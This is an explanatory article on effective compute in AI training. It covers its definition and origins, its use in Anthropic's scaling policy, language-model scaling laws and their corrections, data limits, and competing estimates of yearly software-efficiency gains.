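# Effective compute: when more computing power makes AI more capable

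## What is effective compute?

Effective compute measures how much training has gone into an AI model, counting better methods as well as more computing power. Two developers can use the same computing power and produce models of very different ability because one has better training methods or better data. Effective compute expresses that advantage as the extra computing power the other developer would need to match the better model without improving its own methods or data. Forecasters treat effective compute as the main input to AI capability. For over two years, the AI company Anthropic used it to decide when to retest its models for dangerous abilities.

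### Basic terms

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer used to train it. People write these large totals with exponents, so 3e25 means a 3 followed by 25 zeros. Inference compute is the arithmetic used to run the finished model, including to produce any reasoning it writes out before it answers. Effective compute normally refers only to training.

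The first and broadest stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The loss is the model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, and lower is better. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers cannot tell from a low loss whether a model can repair a program or answer a chemistry question, so they also use benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks.

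Graphs of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies compute by the same factor, usually ten. The distance from 1e24 to 1e25 operations is the same as from 1e25 to 1e26, although the second step adds ten times as many operations. Multiplying compute by four therefore moves a point the same distance to the right wherever it starts.

### Two curves and a gap

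Suppose a developer trains a series of models with more and more compute, using the same recipe (network design, training procedure and way of choosing data) for each. Plotting their performance, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, gives a rising curve. If the developer then improves the recipe and trains a second series, the new curve has the same shape but lies to the left of the old one, because each level of performance now takes less compute. The horizontal gap between the curves is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new recipe cuts the compute needed for a given performance.

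Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to calculate it:

1. Train a model with compute C on the old recipe, as efficiently as that recipe allows, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old recipe would need to reach that second, higher performance.
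4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old recipe would need five times the compute to match the improved model, the gain is 5. The third step is the hard one because nobody may have trained the larger model needed for the comparison, so often only a lower bound is possible. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 20 times its training compute. The gain from the tools on those tests was therefore more than 20, but there wasn't enough data to determine how much more.

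Effective compute follows in one line, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives as the usual definition:

**effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute**

If a training run uses 3e25 FLOP and a recipe four times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 4 × 3e25, or 1.2e26 FLOP, relative to last year's recipe. The computers performed only 3e25 operations, but a developer using last year's recipe would have needed 1.2e26 to train an equally good model.

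The words "in last year's terms" matter because an effective compute figure can't be interpreted without a stated reference method. Measured against this year's recipe, the same run counts as 3e25. If last year's recipe was itself three times as efficient as the one before it, the run counts as 3.6e26 in that earlier recipe's terms.

The plot of the two curves also gives a second way to find effective compute. A horizontal line from the new model's point on the new curve meets the old curve at the model's effective compute. This method requires only the model's performance and a reliable old curve, without a separate estimate of the gain or knowledge of what produced it.

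Anything that moves the curve to the left counts as software progress. Many writers call this algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI considers that name slightly inaccurate because better data may account for most of the improvement.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of effective compute goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Researchers at the time mostly reported progress as record scores, without accounting for the compute used. Gains in these scores are hard to add up, because going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than going from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, instead chose a fixed level of performance and measured how the compute needed to reach it fell over time.

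Their yardstick was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They took public versions of later networks, trained each one until it did as well, and counted the operations. OpenAI published the results in teraflop/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64e16 FLOP. In FLOP they come to roughly this:

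| Network | Year | Training compute to match AlexNet | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2.7e17 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.1e16 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 2.4e16 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.3e16 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 1.0e16 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 6.0e15 | 44× |

A 44-fold fall in the compute required between 2012 and 2019 means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's Law, the trend of chip density doubling about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain. GoogLeNet did more arithmetic than AlexNet on each pass through the training images but needed only an eleventh as many passes. EfficientNet needed a twenty-second as many passes as AlexNet and did half as much arithmetic on each.

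The figure of 44 is less exact than it looks because it depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown note that if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A small change in how they scheduled the training of the newer networks often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The rate of improvement also varied by task. In English-to-French translation, a design called the Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute.

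OpenAI compared the finding to inflation. A unit of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so compute from different years needs adjusting before it can be compared, just as dollars do.

Hernandez and Brown introduced the term "effective compute" to combine growth in compute with gains in efficiency. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. By 2018 each unit of compute also went 25 times as far, on the AlexNet measure, so effective compute had risen 7.5-million-fold. To define the term, they imagined scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched the models of 2018. They then asked how much more compute this would have taken than training the 2018 models did.

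Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest, and they suspected that 25 was too low. Their method measures efficiency gains only after a capability exists, so it misses whatever made the capability feasible in the first place. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and nobody had measured how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up an older game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more.

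### What people use it for

Effective compute appeals to forecasters because it measures several sources of progress in a single unit. Training runs grow because chips improve and companies spend more, and models also improve because researchers have better ideas. Hernandez and Brown plotted all three as parts of one rising line. A forecaster can project each part separately and multiply the results. Software perhaps contributes a several-fold gain each year, though the estimates vary enormously.

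The unit also allows comparisons between models released years apart. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4 at roughly 100,000 to one million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier. It also reflects the fact that a fixed amount of hardware can train more capable models as training methods improve. Epoch AI points out that if better methods spread easily, much smaller groups can later achieve a capability that only the richest laboratories can afford today.

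The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run (Anthropic, 2023). It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from later tuning and from tools. The tests were meant to give warning when effective compute would still have to grow sixfold before a model became dangerous. That margin is larger than the fourfold testing interval, so a model should not be able to become dangerous between tests.

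Anthropic loosened the scheme in October 2024, lengthening the three-month interval to six months and dropping the sixfold buffer. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its history of the policy that its techniques could not make confident predictions about such a buffer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and defined effective compute by the second route described above. A K-fold increase in effective compute meant the improvement in performance that the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute. This definition is practical for a company that wants to know when a model has become notably stronger, whatever the reason. But it makes effective compute a performance score on a different scale, so effective compute can't also serve as evidence that compute drives performance. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and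 reserved the right to replace it. The company had no metric for fine-tuning and similar improvements after pre-training, and used a period of six months instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, no longer contains the fourfold rule. The version dated July instead commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Effective compute still appears in a footnote, which explains what it would mean for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would make it 81-fold (9 × 9), which is exactly twice the distance on a logarithmic scale.

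In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold, on the strength of what it expects from future models, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports. When the independent evaluator METR measured the company's pace that month, it used an index of benchmark scores rather than effective compute, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

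### Two built-in assumptions

The formula's single multiplier works only if the two curves are parallel. A recipe that is four times as efficient at 1e22 FLOP must still be four times as efficient at 1e26 FLOP. If the gain varies with the amount of compute, the improvement is scale-dependent.

Hernandez and Brown's calculation relies on this. Their thought experiment is about how much compute old methods would need to match new performance, but they measured how little compute new methods need to match old performance. The short essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that people often conflate the two. If the curves are parallel, the confusion is harmless, because the gap in compute is the same at every level of performance. If they spread apart as compute increases, the first figure is larger than the second, and a 25-fold gain at AlexNet's modest level of performance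 is no guide to the gain at the scale of the largest runs.

The other assumption is that "performance" means one thing. The vertical axis of the picture shows one measure of performance, and choosing another can change the gain, so an improvement may have no single gain. Davidson and colleagues' most uneven case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. The tuning's compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others.

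Anthropic planned to deal with this by taking a weighted average over datasets in areas such as coding and science, but the result then depends on the weights. Extra training compute tends to help a model at most things, whereas a better technique may help at only a few. Davidson and colleagues therefore caution that a technique that matches the effect of five times the training compute on one benchmark may be worth less overall than five times the compute.

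## How does training compute lower a model's prediction error?

When performance is measured by loss, its relationship to compute has a well-tested form. Loss follows a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor multiplies loss by another fixed factor, whatever the starting point. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes them as fundamentally about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data.

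### The straight line

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. At a loss of 1.94, the model is about as uncertain as if seven tokens were equally likely to come next. At 1.86, that number falls to about six and a half.

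Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the pattern for the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in compute over eight orders of magnitude. The exponent was 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Each further 11% reduction in loss therefore requires another tenfold increase in compute. Changing the network's shape, by varying the ratio of width to depth as much as 40-fold, affected loss only slightly.

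### Larger models or more text?

A developer can spend extra compute on more parameters or on more tokens. The cost depends on the two multiplied together:

**C = 6ND**

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

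Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into making the model larger, with the best number of parameters, N, growing in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Several developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 the largest models had 175 to 530 billion parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

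Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the earlier estimate of how best to divide compute between model size and training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed compute at nine levels and varied the size of the model within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. Third, they fitted a formula to all the runs. In the three estimates, the best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

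"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more text would predict better than Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large collection of different kinds of writing, and cost less to run. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb.

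Two careful studies of the same kind of network gave developers very different advice. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs never reached the low learning rates that further reduce a model's error at the end of training. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

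Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the set-up a step at a time, using over 900 training runs in total. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

| Set-up | Growth of the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | C^0.84 |
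| Also counting the arithmetic in the network's last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also matching the fall in learning rate to each run's length | C^0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with no fall in learning rate | C^0.50 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already partly corrected a raw figure of 0.88. The warm-up is an opening period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, and small models needed extra text just to get past it. This inflated their data needs, so data seemed to matter less as models grew.

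Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. The count left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into numbers. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a large one. When Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's own formula, left out the embeddings and looked only at models of Kaplan's sizes, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Both studies support Chinchilla's proportions and trace the error to details that matter less as models grow.

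### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

- L is the loss the formula predicts.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can predict natural writing perfectly.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
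- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B and b playing the same roles.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a predicted error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher's figures give 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Gopher's extra parameters make the second term 0.031 lower than Chinchilla's, but its smaller amount of training text makes the third term 0.088 higher.

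Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly, multiplies both N and D by about 3.2. The formula then gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. Using the whole increase for parameters would lower the loss only to 1.89. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 1.85 on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

These constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The terms for model size barely changed, but b rose from 0.28 to 0.37, B from 411 to 2,085 (with a standard error of about 1,300) and E from 1.69 to 1.82. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program stopping before it reached the best fit. Rounding b to two decimal places added to the error.

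There had been a clue in the original paper. Its constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although its other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. The new constants also give about 20. The old and new constants predict these losses when parameters and tokens grow equally:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
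|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9e23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 5.9e24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 5.9e25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

These small differences in the constants have a large effect on estimates of effective compute. If a new recipe lowers the loss by 0.05 at Chinchilla's scale, its compute-equivalent gain is about 4.5 with the 2022 constants and nearly nine with the 2024 constants. Epoch AI cautioned in its summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* that many results based on the old constants, including some of its own, might need revising.

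The straight line also can't continue forever, because there is an irreducible loss, E. Only the part of the loss above E follows a power law, and with the 2024 constants that part falls by about a third for each tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a floor, which is one reason their exponent was so much smaller. They still expected the line to level off, and calculated that their laws would contradict each other at around 9e23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

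### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory for any of their laws. Hoffmann and colleagues drew the three terms of their formula from standard learning theory, but the theory they cited suggests exponents of about a half, well above the ones they measured. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for these laws.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) assumes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills or facts, each of which it either has or lacks. Some are useful in almost every sentence and others in one document in a million. A model learns them in order of usefulness, and a larger model learns more of them. If their usefulness falls off as a power law, as the frequency of words does, then the total usefulness of those still unlearned is also a power law in the number learned. A model may learn each one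 suddenly, but the loss averages over so many that it falls smoothly.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021) gives a geometric explanation. Real data varies in far fewer independent ways than its raw format allows, so it lies close to a surface with a smaller number of dimensions, d. Training examples are points on that surface, and the model interpolates between them. Halving the distance between points takes 2 times as many points on a line, 4 times as many on a plane and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. Error therefore falls as a power of the amount of data, and the exponent is smaller when d is larger. A similar argument applies to the number of parameters, which limits how finely a model can map the surface. On this account, error falls slowly for language models because language varies in many independent ways.

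Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of a language model's prediction error to overlap between the features it represents. The model has to represent many more features of text than it has dimensions to store them in, so the features interfere with one another. The loss from this interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. Extra layers help mainly by averaging out errors.

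These explanations may be compatible, since one could describe the data and the other how a network handles it. But if Michaud and colleagues are right, particular abilities can appear abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth, whereas the geometric account gives no reason to expect such jumps.

### When text runs short

The loss formula assumes that nearly every token is new to the model. This becomes harder to achieve as compute grows, because under Chinchilla's proportions the text required grows with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to exhaust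 this stock between 2026 and 2032.

Commercial practice uses up text even faster. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model billions of times often prefers a smaller one trained on far more text, because it is cheaper to run. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

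The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe this decline as predictable, so a planner can still forecast the loss by counting repeated tokens as worth less than new ones. Four passes over a stock of 300 trillion tokens would provide the equivalent of about 1,200 trillion. At Chinchilla's proportions, this would allow about 16 times as much compute as a single pass.

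Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. Its value depends on the kind of synthetic data and how it is mixed with natural text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that training only on model-rephrased web text was no faster than training on the original web text. But a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast when the data budget was large. Training only on model-written textbooks gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text.

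The 2026 essay *The sample efficiency black hole* treats reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds already, so developers also pay experts in each field for worked examples. The essay estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times the roughly 200 million words' worth a person receives by adulthood. It argues that models have improved mainly because developers supply more and better data, rather than because models learn more from each example. As indirect evidence, it notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and reasons that rivals can copy data through a public service much more easily than training techniques.

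### Extrapolating the line

Forecasters care most about runs larger than any yet attempted, where a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. The mistakes in the Kaplan and Chinchilla fits went unnoticed for two years or more, although both papers were among the most influential in the field. Other work may be harder to check, because researchers often leave out details needed to reproduce a fit, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws. The survey also found that seemingly minor differences in the choice of formula can matter a great deal.

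Predictions based on small models can also be wrong for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results and got different slopes, which suggested that the best models for very large compute budgets might be smaller than they had predicted. They had only two large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, to check against. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models to find out which practices give the most accurate predictions. They recommend using losses from partway through training as well as final losses, and found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target.

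Even a perfect forecast of loss would be little help in predicting what a model can do, because loss is an average over tokens, most of which have no bearing on whether the model can prove a theorem or find a bug. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve results on useful tasks, and warned that smooth progress in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher but did worse on four of the 57 subjects in a standard set of exam questions, including college mathematics and formal logic.

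## How fast has effective compute grown, and how do we know?

The yearly growth of effective compute is the growth of training compute multiplied by the growth of software efficiency. Training compute is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, the trend among the top five models rose about 10,000-fold. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP.

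Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, running them for longer and switching to better ones. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, which fits the overall rate.

Researchers can't count software progress in the same way, so they infer it from existing models, using each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, puts the gain at twofold to sixfold a year, citing a single study from 2024. Other estimates range from under twofold to sixtyfold.

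### Finding the cheapest model at a fixed level

The more intuitive method tracks how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability:

1. Choose a level, such as a score on a set of benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach it, and note its training compute.
3. Add each later model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot these record-setters by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute required.

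*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, applies this kind of analysis to models from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16-fold each year, taking the median across levels. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gave a fall of nearly 60-fold.

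For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the extra inference compute offsets some of the saving in training compute.

The estimated compute needed to reach a given capability level fell twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold a year at another. The 30,000-fold estimate starts with Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. Software did not improve that much in a week. Dropping Grok 3 still leaves a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year, because the data for that level cover only seven months and the method extrapolates short gaps to yearly rates. In a more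 extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would be a 240-million-fold gain.

Even with plenty of data, estimates depend on the performance threshold chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites an analysis of image recognition in which the time for the compute requirement to halve differed about tenfold between thresholds.

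### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method avoids choosing a level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), started from Chinchilla's loss formula and let parameters and data each become more useful over time:

**L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. The effective number of parameters, N × e^(gt), is how many parameters a model built with the methods of the reference date would have needed to perform equally well, and g is the rate at which this number grows relative to N. Likewise, D × e^(ht) is the effective number of training tokens, which grows relative to D at the rate h. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, the software part of effective compute grows at the rate g + h and doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years.

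A fitting program finds the constants that best reproduce the losses of real models. Comparing large and small models from the same year shows how much size and data help, which fixes a and b. Comparing similar models from different years shows how much the passage of time helps, which fixes g and h. In practice, later models are usually both larger and better designed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

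Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on one of three standard collections of text. About 230 had the details they needed, and they used at most three from any one publication. They tried around 90 versions of the formula, judging each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, software alone doubled effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across the versions, the median doubling time was 7.5 months, or about threefold growth a year, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

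Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that software improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so by this estimate it contributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because their data show no gain of even 10,000-fold and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

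Loss on old text collections is a narrow measure, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced it with a single capability score for each of 179 models, estimated from their results on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that:

**S = k × ln(C) + q**

S is the score, C is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute, and q is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from families of models that share a recipe but differ in compute. Three families were usable, all from Meta's Llama series with four models each, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, q can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

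That result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Llama 3.1's k is lower, so compute explains less of the progress, and Ho and colleagues attribute the rest to software. They don't know why Llama 3.1 differs. Across the three families, their estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

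A third version of the approach uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated from two model families that doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. At that rate, growth in compute explains only part of the growth in horizons. Attributing the rest to software gives a software gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly twofold to 37-fold. This figure includes progress in post-training, the stages after pre-training, which Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate leaves out.

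### The estimates side by side

Two further figures pool evidence from several sources. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. He gave the most weight to the fall in the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, because he was studying how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. The other figure is a personal best guess by Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI.

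| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated later with more data) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at a fixed score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
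| Tadepalli | Four estimates, mainly of inference efficiency | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement on all the evidence, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Training compute grows fivefold a year, so multiplying these software growth rates by five gives the growth rate of effective compute. If software improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and about 3,400-fold in three years. If software improves tenfold a year, it grows 50-fold a year and 125,000-fold in three years. Anson Ho's 80% interval corresponds to growth of between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

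He calls the evidence shoddy but still thinks software efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because quite different methods agree on that rough rate. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does far better on a broad set of exam questions, and the size of the difference implies that efficiency grew twofold to fivefold a year.

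The uncertainty strongly affects some forecasts. Tadepalli models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

### Why they disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Forecasters often want to know how fast better software raises the capability of the best models. Catch-up is probably faster, because later developers know the goal is achievable and can learn from the first models to reach it.

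They can also train on those models' output. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed 3% of the teacher's training compute. Researchers usually count just the student's training compute, so this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't let the developer with the largest computer build a more capable model. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their 2025 estimate, while MIRI included them.

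Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers estimate it or leave the model out. OpenAI's o1 is absent from MIRI's data for this reason. It probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made that line less steep. Large underestimates distort the results more than large overestimates, because a figure that is much too low creates a false record for efficiency, while one that is much too high usually drops out of the analysis. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave about 200-fold a year until its author corrected a couple of such errors.

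A deeper weakness of the statistical approach is that Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula treats software quality as a function of the date, as if all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this can bias the estimate in either direction. If more skilled developers also use more data, the formula attributes gains from their skill to the data and underestimates software progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper. A true gain of 45% a year came out as 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5.

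Whitfill also found a hint that the estimated rate of progress is biased upwards. Controlled experiments put b, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the effect of time by this exponent, so an exponent that is too low inflates the rate. On a first pass, Whitfill estimates that the growth rate could be overstated ninefold. A threefold gain per year would then become a gain of about 13% per year.

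That correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of most versions of their formula, which by itself makes the fitted exponents smaller. They report that including it made little difference to the doubling time.

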